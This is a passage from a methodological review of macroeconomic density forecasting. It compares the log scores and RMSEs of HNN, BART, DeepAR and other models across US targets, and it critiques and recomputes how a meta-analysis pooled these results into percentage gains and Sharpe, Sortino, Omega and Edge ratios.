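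The long window shows a different failure. Both windows share their first 52 quarters, so the difference between a model's two total scores, divided by the number of added quarters, is its average score over those quarters. For GDP, the added quarters are the eight in 2021 and 2022. DeepAR's year-ahead scores total about −147 by the end of 2019 and +76 by the end of 2022, so it averaged 27.9 over those eight quarters, while the AR averaged −3.1. A normal density of roughly the right width would score 27.9 only if the outcome fell about eight standard deviations from its centre. Yet DeepAR's RMSE over the whole window is 0.99, so its point forecasts were ordinary and its densities were much too narrow.

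The network with GARCH had the opposite problem. When 2021 and 2022 were included, its RMSE a year ahead rose from 0.88 to 1.46 for GDP and from 0.69 to 2.20 for unemployment. Forecasts for 2021 started from 2020 data, which were unlike anything in the training sample. But GARCH had widened the network's densities after the 2020 shock, so its log scores worsened only slightly, from −3.52 to −3.36 for GDP and from 0.06 to 0.34 for unemployment. For unemployment, DeepAR has a much lower RMSE than this network (0.73 against 2.20), but the network's log score is better by more than two and a half nats a quarter.

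### Unemployment

The worst mismatch between point and density forecasts before the pandemic belongs to BART, one quarter ahead:

| 2007–2019 | HNN | BART | DeepAR | Bayesian linear | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.37 | 1.87 | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.18 |

BART has a respectable RMSE of 0.87, but its log score is lower than the AR's by 2.05 nats a quarter, or 107 nats in total. A well-centred normal density would lose that much if its standard deviation were 38% of the correct size in every quarter. A standard deviation about 13 times too large in every quarter would produce the same loss, but that is implausible. The trees probably overfitted past unemployment, which made the estimated variance too small and left the density far too narrow when unemployment jumped in 2008 and 2009.

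A year ahead, BART scores 0.65 and HNN −0.17 with almost the same RMSE, and the R² of BART's widths is −5.58. Widths that are too small can't explain an R² that low, since even a width of zero in every quarter would give about −1.75 if the errors were normal, and a value closer to zero if they had heavier tails. BART's densities must therefore have been much too wide in some quarters, probably the calmer ones that followed a run of large errors. Its GDP densities were also too wide after the pandemic, and the R² of their widths over the long window is −22.20. In 2021 and 2022, its one-quarter-ahead GDP densities scored about 0.7 worse than the AR's, which is the loss expected from a density three times too wide.

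So BART's variance is too small before a shock and too large after one. The problem also appears in euro area data. For industrial production six steps ahead, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report a much worse log score for BART than for the AR (above 10 in both windows, against −4.31 and −4.12), although BART's RMSE was clearly lower.

### Share returns and housing starts

Share returns are hard to forecast, and the point forecasts in the two tables barely differ from the benchmark's. One quarter ahead, HNN's point forecast is slightly worse than the AR's, but its log score is 0.20 better, so the whole gain comes from the width of its forecast distribution. This is the clearest case in the exercise for a variance that responds to leading indicators. The gain did not continue after 2019. In the 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022, HNN's log score averaged about −1.4 and the AR's about −1.6.

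DeepAR's year-ahead score for share returns is 4.99 before the pandemic, against −1.16 for the AR and −1.27 for HNN. The centre of its density was no worse than most, with an RMSE of 1.02. Its total loss relative to the AR is 320 nats, which could come from half a dozen outcomes about ten standard deviations from the centre, or from a density only 25% as wide as it should be in every quarter. Subtracting one window from the other shows that DeepAR averaged −1.4 from 2020 to 2022, level with the AR, so the failure came before 2020. The 2008 crash is the most obvious candidate for the cause.

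HNN avoids this problem even though Goulet Coulombe and colleagues train it on the same normal likelihood. The recurrent design does not explain the difference. They also built a version of HNN from LSTM cells, the memory cells that DeepAR uses, and kept HNN's safeguards (the fixed average variance, the held-out errors and the recalibration).

| Year-ahead log score | DeepAR | HNN with LSTM cells | HNN |
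|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns, 2007–2019 | 4.99 | −1.28 | −1.27 |
| GDP, 2007–2022 | 1.27 | −3.61 | −3.61 |
| Unemployment, 2007–2022 | 2.91 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The recurrent version comes close to the ordinary HNN in every row and avoids DeepAR's collapses. This is strong evidence that the safeguards prevent the collapses, but it isn't conclusive, because DeepAR also differs in other ways, such as its training schedule.

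Housing starts are HNN's weakest target. Before the pandemic, its log score one quarter ahead differs from the AR's by a negligible 0.01. Over the long window, HNN's errors are 14% smaller than the AR's but its log score is 0.08 worse, so its forecast widths worsen the score by about 0.23 a quarter. The AR's widths tracked the size of its own errors better than any rival's, with an R² of 0.36 before the pandemic against 0.14 for HNN. Volatility in housing starts rises and falls slowly, which suits a model that reacts to recent errors. A year ahead, the AR's log score averaged −1.1 in 2020–2022, about the same as before, while HNN's averaged 0.3.

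### Inflation

Before the pandemic, the plain network with GARCH had the best density for inflation one quarter ahead, at −3.82. The same network with stochastic volatility scored −3.74, HNN −3.63 and the AR −3.26. HNN and the plain network had nearly identical RMSEs, so the difference in their scores comes from the density around the centre. HNN's intervals were about the right width on average, and its 68% interval contained 67.3% of the outcomes (35 of 52). But the R² of its widths was −0.06, and the highest for any model was DeepAR's 0.15. The size of inflation surprises in those years was close to unpredictable, so a forward-looking variance offered little advantage, and the extra movement in HNN's widths hurt its score.

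One quarter may explain much of the AR's poor average. In the last quarter of 2008, consumer prices fell by about 2.3% as oil prices collapsed. A normal density for quarterly inflation with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points would score 19.9 in that quarter, against about −4.1 in a typical one. That difference would add 0.46 to an average over 52 quarters, more than the 0.37 gap between the AR and HNN.

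Then came the surge of 2021 and 2022. The next table applies the subtraction to every row and gives each model's average log score in the added quarters, which are 2021–2022 for GDP and unemployment and 2020–2022 for the rest:

| Target, quarters ahead | HNN | BART | DeepAR | Network with GARCH | Bayesian linear | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 | −3.5 | −2.6 | −3.6 | −2.5 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
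| GDP, 4 | −3.0 | −2.6 | 27.9 | −2.3 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Inflation, 1 | −2.5 | 5.7 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Share returns, 1 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Housing starts, 1 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Housing starts, 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

The figures come from rounded averages, so differences of 0.1 are meaningless. The AR is best or level with the best in five of the seven rows, and HNN clearly beats it only for GDP one quarter ahead and unemployment. Most of HNN's advantage in this exercise therefore comes from before 2020.

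For inflation, the ranking of the models nearly reverses after 2020. BART is last in both periods. From best to worst, the other models before 2020 were the network with GARCH, the network with stochastic volatility, HNN, the Bayesian linear model, DeepAR and the AR. Afterwards the order was the AR, DeepAR, HNN, the Bayesian linear model, the network with GARCH and the network with stochastic volatility. DeepAR leads over the long window, at −3.52 against −3.47 for the network with GARCH and −3.41 for HNN, because it was mediocre in the first period and good in the second, though best in neither.

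The two plain networks differ only in their volatility model, and that choice can matter a lot. In the added quarters, the GARCH version averaged −2.0 and the stochastic volatility version +1.7, a gap of more than 40 nats over three years. GARCH can raise the variance sharply after one large error, whereas stochastic volatility tends to attribute part of the first such error to chance.

HNN's intervals were too narrow during the surge. Its 68% interval contained 40 of 64 outcomes over the long window, but only 5 of the last 12, when about 8 would be expected. A correctly calibrated interval would contain 5 or fewer of 12 outcomes by chance about one time in twenty.

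Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had more success with the version of HNN that has separate hemispheres for expectations, economic slack and commodity prices. Its one-quarter-ahead scores were −3.87 before the pandemic and −3.60 over the long window, better than those of any general-purpose model in both periods. Its economic structure helped while inflation was low, but not in the added quarters, when inflation took off. In those quarters, this version averaged −2.4, no better than the ordinary HNN, and its interval also contained 5 of the 12 outcomes.

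The pattern is similar for forecasts a year ahead. Before 2020, the network with stochastic volatility beat HNN, scoring −3.63 against −3.48. Over the long window, the AR had the best score, −3.40 against HNN's −3.30.

### Evidence from other studies

The most durable result in this literature is that density forecasts improve when a model's variance can change over time. In 2011 Todd Clark added stochastic volatility to Bayesian vector autoregressions and tested them on real-time US data for GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate. The densities became materially more accurate. US volatility had fallen in the mid-1980s and risen again in 2008, so a model with constant variance produced densities that were too wide for two decades and then too narrow. Ferreira and colleagues call stochastic volatility a crucial ingredient of such models and note that many later studies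 confirmed Clark's finding.

Researchers have found that a changing variance matters less in vector autoregressions that use flexible methods, such as regression trees and Gaussian processes, than in linear ones. Part of what a linear model treats as changing variance may be a nonlinear relationship that the trees can fit. The BART results above are a reason not to rely on this, because that model's densities were poorly calibrated even with stochastic volatility. Neural networks seem to benefit more from stochastic volatility. Hauzenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian neural networks for macroeconomic analysis*, added it to the errors and used shrinkage priors to switch off irrelevant neurons. Their networks produced better point and density forecasts than other machine-learning methods. HNN and the Bayesian network control overfitting in quite different ways, and both do well, which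 suggests that controlling it matters more than how it is done.

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, compared the two targets directly. Using US data from 1959 to 2010 and a rolling estimation window, they tested whether each model's normal density was correctly calibrated, rather than ranking the models. Most of the models were small regressions with one extra predictor each. The others were factor models, Bayesian vector autoregressions, and equal-weighted and Bayesian averages of the small regressions.

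Their tests work on the probability integral transform. Some check whether its values are evenly spread, including one that puts extra weight on the tails. Others check for patterns over time, since values that stay near 0 or 1 for several quarters and then near 0.5 for several more suggest that the forecasts' width adjusts too slowly. The rest check whether forecasts were well calibrated in one period but not the next.

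| | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven spread | Fewer models rejected | More models rejected, at both horizons |
| Patterns over time | Weaker | Stronger, especially in the squares |
| Breaks | More pronounced | Less pronounced |
| Best-calibrated average | Equal weights, a year ahead | Bayesian weights, a quarter ahead |

The pattern in the squares means that the normal densities for inflation were too narrow for stretches and too wide for others, a fault that GARCH and stochastic volatility correct. For output growth, the main problem was a change between periods. Averaging fixed much of this for both targets, but not everywhere. The equal-weighted average failed for inflation a year ahead. The Bayesian average failed for growth, on the uniformity of the transform a quarter ahead and on stability a year ahead. Running many tests on many models also produces some rejections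 by chance, so the broad contrast between the targets is more reliable than any single test result.

Researchers disagree about whether models need separate equations for the tails. In *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting*, Surprenant (2025) compared vector autoregressions estimated percentile by percentile with versions that had constant variance, GARCH or stochastic volatility. The test covered 112 monthly US variables over 40 years, at horizons of one to twelve months. The quantile model often did significantly better and almost never significantly worse, and labour-market variables were among those that gained most. Other work has found that Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility give much the same percentiles as quantile regression, which would make the extra equations redundant. The breadth of Surprenant's test favours its result. The labour-market gains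 also agree with the finding of Chi and colleagues that predictors help most with the upper tail of unemployment, and with HNN's best R² in the five-target exercise, 0.49, which was for unemployment a year ahead.

More elaborate volatility models have brought less consistent gains. Hiraki and colleagues tested one version of their model in which the common factors persist from quarter to quarter and one in which they don't. The persistent version beat the benchmark on more variables in the 2008 crisis, but the other version did better in the pandemic, so a forecaster choosing between them in 2019 based on the 2008 results would have picked the wrong one. The evidence for skewness is also mixed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it improves forecasts, but their skewed model forecast US output badly in the pandemic.

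In the euro area, the evidence on growth-at-risk favours models that combine several kinds of risk indicator over those that use one, though their performance changes over time. In Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' exercise, HNN led on US share returns but not on euro area ones, where an AR with GARCH beat it one step ahead in both windows, scoring −1.99 against −1.95 in one and −1.67 against −1.53 in the other (lower is better).

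### Why GDP and inflation favour different models

Three differences between the two series account for most of the contrast, and they don't all have equal support.

GDP's bad quarters come in recessions, and some indicators in a large dataset move before recessions begin. These indicators help a model with many predictors centre its forecasts more accurately, and they help a model like HNN set the width of its densities. The biggest inflation surprise before 2020 came from an oil price collapse. No model in the five-target exercise had widths that tracked the size of inflation errors at all well, so a variance that adjusts only after large errors was at no disadvantage.

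The second difference is persistence, and it is the one the five-target results support best. Inflation rose in 2021 and stayed high, a pattern that an autoregression (AR) estimated on data including the 1970s follows easily. Over the long window, the AR's RMSE for inflation was 1.00, against 1.14 for HNN, 1.17 for the plain networks and 1.23 for the Bayesian linear model. Relationships learned mostly from decades of low inflation pulled the forecasts of these other models in the wrong direction. GDP growth is much less persistent, so an AR has little to exploit, and only DeepAR in the table had a worse year-ahead density for GDP.

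The third is volatility. Rossi and Sekhposyan's results suggest that the spread of inflation surprises drifts for years, while the spread of growth surprises has had long eras interrupted by short bursts. This would favour simple, persistent volatility models for inflation. The success of GARCH before 2020 fits that explanation, but the collapse of the network with stochastic volatility after 2020 fits it less well.

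Much of this explanation rests on a single surge in inflation. The 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022 decide the long-window ranking for inflation, and they include both the fall in prices during the lockdowns and the rise that followed. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that professional forecasters' errors for both output growth and inflation also rose dramatically after the pandemic. Which inflation model a forecaster should choose now depends on whether the next few years will look more like 2012 or more like 2022. The 64-quarter average doesn't help with that choice, because it weights the two periods by how many quarters each happened to last.

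## Pooling results across targets, horizons and metrics

Someone who wants to use one of these models on a sixth target needs a summary of how it did on the first five. Goulet Coulombe provides one in his 2026 meta-analysis by applying the measures he uses on a series of quarterly gains (the Sharpe, Sortino, Omega and Edge ratios) to the 20 cells of the five-target exercise. Here, the ratios measure how reliably a model beats the benchmark across forecasting problems instead of across quarters.

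### From twenty cells to one row

The procedure has five steps for each model and each metric:

1. In every cell, take the model's score P(model) and the benchmark's score P(benchmark). The score is either the RMSE or the average log score over the evaluation window.
2. Convert the pair into a percentage gain, R = 100 × (P(benchmark) − P(model)) / P(benchmark).
3. Average the 20 gains.
4. Compute their standard deviation, which measures the spread across cells.
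5. Compute the ratios from the 20 gains as if they were 20 quarters.

An RMSE of 0.90 relative to the benchmark is a gain of 10%. The pooled results omit maximum drawdown because it depends on the order of the cells, which have no natural order.

Each cell contributes a single average, so the method can't detect a failure that good quarters in the same cell make up for.

These are the published results for point forecasts:

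| RMSE | Mean gain (%) | Spread | Sharpe | Sortino | Edge | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNN | 11.8 | 13.9 | 0.85 | 1.62 | 1.97 | 2.1 |
| BART | 10.6 | 11.0 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| Bayesian linear | 5.2 | 13.8 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| DeepAR | 3.8 | 10.1 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Network with GARCH | −1.7 | 21.6 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| Network with stochastic volatility | −1.7 | 21.6 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.9 |

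And these are the results for densities:

| Log score | Mean gain (%) | Spread | Sharpe | Sortino | Edge | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNN | 17.1 | 35.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 2.4 |
| Network with GARCH | 5.9 | 26.0 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian linear | 3.4 | 21.6 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| Network with stochastic volatility | 1.9 | 28.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| BART | −47.7 | 115.3 | −0.41 | −0.30 | 1.34 | 0.4 |
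| DeepAR | −99.7 | 149.7 | −0.67 | −0.52 | 2.10 | 0.0 |

HNN and BART perform about equally well on point forecasts. HNN gains slightly more on average, but BART's gains vary less, and their Sortino ratios are the same. On density forecasts, HNN has the largest mean gain, while BART and DeepAR do far worse than the benchmark. Goulet Coulombe concludes that HNN "dominates decisively" in density forecasting.

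### Why BART is reliable on one metric only

The RMSE ignores the width and tails of a density, which are what BART gets wrong. The logarithm of the RMSE ratio, the rough measure also used in the target-by-target comparison, shows how much of a gain in nats comes from the centre. Averaged over the cells, more accurate centres should have given HNN and BART a gain of about 0.09 nats a quarter each over the autoregression (AR). HNN actually gained 0.18, while BART lost 0.39, measured over 18 cells (all except the two for share returns a year ahead). The shape and width of BART's densities therefore lowered its score by almost half a nat a quarter.

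Three cells account for about 70% of the nats that BART lost: the two for unemployment one quarter ahead and the long-window cell for inflation one quarter ahead. In most of the others, BART was slightly worse or slightly better than the AR.

BART is as good a choice as HNN for point forecasts, but a poor one for growth-at-risk or fan charts. The RMSE results don't show this weakness. By contrast, the two plain networks do better on log scores than on RMSE. They have identical centres and a negative mean gain on RMSE, but both have a positive mean gain on log scores because the widths of their forecast densities partly made up for bad point forecasts in 2021 and 2022.

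Readers should therefore pool cells within each metric and then compare the rows, rather than average a model's results across metrics. The average of BART's 10.6 and −47.7, for example, would not show how well it performs in either use.

### A percentage gain needs a meaningful zero

Percentage improvements make sense for RMSE, where zero means a perfect forecast, but not for the log score, where zero has no such meaning because the score shifts with the units of the target. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) defines the skill score, a relative gain, only for scores whose expected value is positive, and explicitly excludes the log score.

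For GDP one quarter ahead in 2007–2019, HNN scored −3.93 and the AR −3.75, a gain of 0.18 nats, or 4.8% of the AR's score in absolute value. If growth were measured in percent instead of decimals, both scores would be 4.61 higher. The AR's score would then be 0.86, and the same 0.18 nats would be a gain of 21%.

The formula above also gives the wrong sign when its denominator, the benchmark's score, is negative, as it is in 18 of the 20 cells. For GDP it gives 0.18 / (−3.75) = −4.8%, so an improvement appears as a loss. Dividing by the score's absolute value corrects the sign but not the scale. For unemployment one quarter ahead in the long window, HNN scored −0.24 and the AR −0.04, so a difference of 0.20 nats becomes a gain of 500%.

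HNN's mean gain is −21% under the formula as written and 44% with absolute values. The published figure of 17.1% matches neither.

### How the published figures were probably calculated

The published means for log scores fit a third convention, which divides each difference by the absolute value of the AR's score, or by 0.5 if that value is below 0.5. With the cell scores that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues reported, this gives 17.1 for HNN, 1.9 for the network with stochastic volatility and −99.7 for DeepAR, all equal to the published figures. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, although the published formula does not include the floor of 0.5.

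It affects only three cells, all for unemployment, and reduces the 500% to 40%, but unemployment still dominates the average. HNN's 20 percentage gains add up to 343, of which the four unemployment cells account for 302. In nats, those four cells account for a little under half of HNN's total gain.

Unemployment has this influence because its scores are in percentage points and happen to be near zero, while the other four targets are in decimals. Rescaling the same forecasts changes the means:

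| Mean gain over the AR | HNN | Network with stochastic volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Units as published | 17.1% | 1.9% |
| Every target in decimals | 4.1% | −4.2% |
| Every target in percent | 22.4% | 8.0% |
| Nats, in any units | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Whether the second network beats the benchmark on average thus depends on whether somebody multiplied the unemployment rate by 100.

The RMSE results do not follow the published formula either. They fit a calculation that divides by the model's RMSE instead of the benchmark's, which turns an RMSE ratio of 0.90 into a gain of 11.1% instead of 10%. This again reproduces the published mean gains, which are 11.8% for HNN, 10.6% for BART and 3.8% for DeepAR. The formula gives 9.3%, 8.8% and 2.9%. The difference matters most when a model does much worse than the benchmark. In the long window, the two plain networks' RMSEs for unemployment a year ahead were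 2.2 times the benchmark's, which is a loss of 120% under the formula but only 55% under the apparent calculation. With the formula, the networks' mean gain would be about −7% instead of −1.7%.

#### The Sortino tie

The denominator of the Sortino ratio should average the squared losses over all cells, including those without a loss. The published ratios are consistent with an average over the losing cells only. On RMSE, BART had one losing cell, pre-pandemic inflation one quarter ahead, where its loss was 6.5% on the table's scale. Its published ratio is 10.6 / 6.5 = 1.62. The same calculation gives 1.62 for HNN, which had three losing cells.

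Averaging over losing cells alone can raise a model's ratio when its results get worse, because small losses dilute a large one. If two of BART's smallest gains had been losses of 1%, its ratio would have risen from 1.62 to 2.7. With the published formulas for both the gain and the ratio, BART's Sortino ratio is 5.6 and HNN's is 2.9. BART was therefore the steadier of the two on point forecasts, with slightly smaller average gains, and the tie in the table results from the way the ratios were calculated.

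#### Spread, Omega and Edge

The published spreads for log scores are close to the recomputed ones but don't match them. With the floor of 0.5, the recomputed spread is 36.9 for HNN, against a published 35.8, and 26.3 for the network with stochastic volatility, against a published 28.5. Rounding in the cell scores could explain the first gap but not the second.

The published Omega ratios are much further off. On RMSE, BART's gains add up to 183 percentage points and its only loss is 7 points, so its Omega should be about 26, but the published value is 2.4. HNN's should be about 11, but it is published as 2.1.

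The Edge column is the least reliable. DeepAR has the best log score, and therefore a positive edge, in one of the 20 cells, inflation one quarter ahead in the long window, where it leads by 0.05 nats. In the other cells it trails the best model by a total of about 31 nats. Its Edge should be 0.05 / 31 multiplied by five (one less than the number of models), or about 0.01, but the published figure is 2.10, the second highest in the column. BART's should be below 0.1, but is published as 1.34.

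The RMSE column has a similar fault. The two plain networks' forecasts have the same centre, so their RMSE is the same in every cell. Neither can beat all its rivals, because it always ties with the other, so both should have an Edge Ratio of zero, but the published value for each is 0.69. Goulet Coulombe uses the Edge column to argue that HNN wins by wide margins, but the cell scores are better evidence for that.

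It is also unclear which benchmark Goulet Coulombe used for densities. His appendix names an autoregression with stochastic volatility, but the AR column in his table of cell scores lists the better of two autoregressions for each target. Results computed with that column match the published means, which suggests that he used it.

### The same cells in nats

Differences in nats avoid these problems because they don't depend on units, signs or a floor. They can also be interpreted directly, which *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) counts as an advantage of the log score over rules that also reward near misses, whose values are harder to interpret without knowing the true distribution.

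*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains the gain in log score in terms of betting. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds based on the benchmark's density, and a gambler spreads all their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to the model's density. The gambler's money is then multiplied by the model's density at the actual outcome divided by the benchmark's, and the logarithm of that ratio is the gain in nats. With an average gain of 0.18, the money typically grows by a factor of 1.19 each quarter. A gambler using DeepAR, which has an average gain of −1.31, would typically keep 27% of their money each quarter.

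A gain of 0.18 nats is also equivalent to making a calibrated forecast's errors 16% smaller. The 16% is close to the published 17.1% only by chance.

These are HNN's gains over the AR in all 20 cells. The last column separately shows the quarters that the long window adds.

| Target, quarters ahead | 2007–2019 | 2007–2022 | Added quarters alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| GDP, 4 | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.1 |
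| Unemployment, 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Inflation, 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −1.1 |
| Inflation, 4 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.8 |
| Share returns, 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.2 |
| Share returns, 4 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.0 |
| Housing starts, 1 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.4 |
| Housing starts, 4 | −0.17 | −0.40 | −1.4 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.13 | −0.3 |

HNN's mean over the 20 cells is 0.18 and its median 0.16. Five cells are negative, four of them for housing starts. The next table applies the published definitions to these gains and to those of three rivals:

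| Gains in nats | Mean | Spread | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega | Worst cell | Cells better than the AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNN | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.75 | 5.7 | −0.40 | 15 of 20 |
| Network with stochastic volatility | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.1 | −0.60 | 10 of 20 |
| BART | −0.39 | 0.79 | −0.49 | −0.46 | 0.2 | −2.05 | 5 of 18 |
| DeepAR | −1.31 | 1.83 | −0.72 | −0.59 | 0.03 | −6.15 | 3 of 20 |

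The four models rank in the same order as in the published table, and the gap between HNN and the rest is just as clear. HNN's Sortino ratio is nearly twice the published figure. The worst-cell column is probably the most useful for a reader who wants to know how badly a model can do. In a typical quarter, HNN's worst result would lose the gambler a third of their money, while DeepAR's would leave them with 0.2% of it.

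### Twenty cells, far fewer results

The calculation so far wrongly treats the 20 cells as separate pieces of evidence. They overlap, mainly because the long window contains the short one. The short window makes up 52 of the long window's 64 quarters for inflation, share returns and housing starts, and 52 of its 60 quarters for GDP and unemployment. Even if gains were independent from quarter to quarter, the averages over the two windows would have a correlation of 0.90 or more. The correlation between HNN's first two columns above is 0.95.

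Nesting the windows also gives more weight to earlier quarters. Quarters before 2020 count in both windows, while later ones count only in the long window, which has 60 or 64 quarters. Because the short window averages over fewer quarters, each earlier quarter has more than twice the influence of each later one on the pooled mean. If every quarter counted once, HNN's mean would be 0.13, as in the long window, instead of 0.18.

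Splitting the sample into two periods that don't overlap would have been more informative. In the added quarters, HNN clearly beat the AR in three of the ten combinations of target and horizon, clearly lost in five and was about level in two. On average, it scored about 0.3 nats worse than the AR. If the two periods count as separate cells with equal weight, HNN's average gain over the AR is close to zero. Equal weights are hard to defend when one period has 52 quarters and the other 8 to 12, but the nested design hides HNN's change from an average gain to an average loss.

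The other models did worse in the added quarters, as this comparison of mean gains in nats shows:

| Model | Combinations of target and horizon | 2007–2019 | Added quarters alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNN | 10 | 0.22 | −0.3 |
| Network with stochastic volatility | 10 | 0.14 | −1.4 |
| Bayesian linear | 8 | 0.11 | −0.4 |
| BART | 9 | −0.25 | −1.8 |
| DeepAR | 10 | −0.94 | −6.3 |

HNN's lead over the Bayesian linear model is small in the later period. HNN's own mean in the added quarters was −0.2 across the eight combinations the table covers for the linear model.

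The remaining ten combinations are not independent either, because the same recessions affect several targets and both horizons. A rough way to allow for some of this is to average each target's four cells first:

| Target | HNN's mean gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.43 |
| GDP | 0.40 |
| Share returns | 0.13 |
| Inflation | 0.10 |
| Housing starts | −0.17 |

If the 20 cells were independent, HNN's mean gain would have a t-statistic of 2.8, which is significant at the 5% level. Using the five target averages instead gives a t-statistic of 1.6, below the 5% threshold of about 2.8 for five observations. Even the 1.6 overstates the evidence, since the five targets share the same quarters. The data don't establish that HNN would beat an autoregression on a sixth target.

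GDP and unemployment account for more than 90% of HNN's total gain over the AR. Without them, its mean gain is 0.02. HNN's advantage is therefore mostly in forecasting the business cycle, and it is likely to help less with series that follow the cycle loosely, such as housing starts in this exercise.

Adding more combinations of target, horizon and metric helps only if they cover new shocks. Surprenant's test of quantile models is therefore strong mainly because it spans 40 years, which contain several recessions instead of one or two. Its 112 variables matter less because many of them move together.

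### The benchmark, the pool and the choice of cells

Changing the benchmark shifts every model's gain in a cell by the same number of nats, so the differences between the models' mean gains, and therefore their ranking, stay the same. Percentage gains lack this property because a new benchmark also changes the denominators, and with them the weight of each cell.

The ratios depend on the benchmark, even when gains are measured in nats. HNN's mean gain over the network with stochastic volatility is 0.17, almost the same as its gain over the AR. But its Sortino ratio is 3.5 against the network and 1.75 against the AR, because the AR is the best of the competing models on housing starts, where HNN loses most. Sortino ratios from studies that use different benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

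Nobody could have known in 2007 which of the two autoregressions would be better for each target. Using the same one throughout would make every other model look slightly better but would not change the gaps between those models.

The choice of cells can also change the ranking, because one very poor score can outweigh many ordinary ones in the mean. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also report four euro area results, for industrial production six steps ahead and share returns one step ahead, each over both windows. Adding these to the pool lowers HNN's mean gain from 0.18 to 0.15 nats, which is still the highest. DeepAR's barely moves, from −1.31 to −1.33. BART's falls from −0.39 to below −1.6 because its density for industrial production failed completely, and BART replaces DeepAR as the worst model.

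This sensitivity is a general weakness of pooled averages of log scores. The median is less affected, but it hides the failures that a study of robustness should reveal. Publishing the mean, the worst cell and all the cell scores lets readers see those failures and choose their own weights. A central bank that cares only about GDP, unemployment and inflation would give the other eight cells no weight, and for that bank HNN's mean gain is 0.31 nats.

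### The winning model is the author's own

Goulet Coulombe developed HNN, ran the exercise with two co-authors and then wrote the meta-analysis in which HNN comes first. The original paper was peer reviewed and appeared in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in spring 2026. Peer review does not remove the usual advantage of developers, who know how to get the best out of their own model and tend to run other models with standard settings.

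The training schedules show how this can happen. DeepAR trained for at most 20 passes through the data and stopped early after five without improvement. HNN trained for up to 100 passes, stopped early after 15 without improvement, and was averaged over 1,000 runs. A specialist might have tuned DeepAR differently for such a short series, or not used it at all. Fitting BART's variance to held-out errors, as HNN's recalibration does, might also have corrected it.

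There is also evidence in the other direction. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues devoted separate slides to housing starts and inflation, two of HNN's weakest targets. They also published the cell scores, which lets outsiders recompute the averages. Their version of HNN with DeepAR's memory cells avoided DeepAR's collapses, so the comparison provides some evidence about the safeguards as well as the tuning.

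An independent team could settle much of this by fixing the targets, horizons and scoring rule in advance, asking each model's developers to choose its settings, and starting the evaluation in 2023, since none of the designs could have been adapted to outcomes from then on. With one outcome per quarter, it would take years to get a firm estimate of average gains, but the test could show much sooner whether any model still collapses.

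### Which conclusions hold up

The strongest result is that HNN avoided the large failures in density forecasting seen with BART and DeepAR. This holds in percentages and in nats, in both periods, and with or without the euro area cells. The gaps are too large for doubts about the benchmark or the number of independent cells to overturn the result. But the evidence comes from a few episodes, mainly the financial crisis and the years after 2019, and depends on the settings the researchers chose for BART and DeepAR.

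HNN's lead over the autoregression (AR) is much less certain. It was clear for GDP and unemployment, and positive on average in the years up to 2019, but after that the AR gave better density forecasts on average. A forecaster choosing between them for a new target has reason to expect that HNN will not fail badly, but little reason to expect a gain of 17%, or of any particular size.

HNN and BART have similar average gains on point forecasts, but BART's worst cells are better than HNN's. The published Omega and Edge ratios can't support any conclusion until they are recomputed.

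## Ranks, win rates and large forecasting competitions

Percentage gains depend on the units of the target, and means in nats depend heavily on a few cells with very poor scores. Ranking the models within each cell avoids both problems, because ranks have no units and a very poor score can only put a model last. But ranks ignore how far apart the models' scores are.

The table gives made-up gains over a benchmark, in nats, for five models on three targets. Each model's rank on the target is in brackets.

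| Model | GDP | Inflation | Unemployment | Mean gain | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 (1) | 0.25 (1) | −1.50 (5) | −0.32 | 2.33 |
| B | 0.20 (2) | 0.12 (3) | 0.10 (3) | 0.14 | 2.67 |
| C | 0.15 (3) | 0.15 (2) | 0.05 (4) | 0.12 | 3.00 |
| D | 0.05 (4) | −0.05 (5) | 0.20 (1) | 0.07 | 3.33 |
| E | 0.00 (5) | 0.02 (4) | 0.15 (2) | 0.06 | 3.67 |

Model A has the best average rank of the five models but the worst mean gain, because it lost 1.50 on unemployment. If it had gained 0.02 there instead, it would still have come fifth on that target and its average rank would be the same, but its mean gain would be 0.19, overtaking model B's as the highest of the five. Model A is a reasonable choice for a user who wants the model most likely to beat its rivals on a new target, but not for a central bank that has to rely on the unemployment forecast.

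### Rank tests

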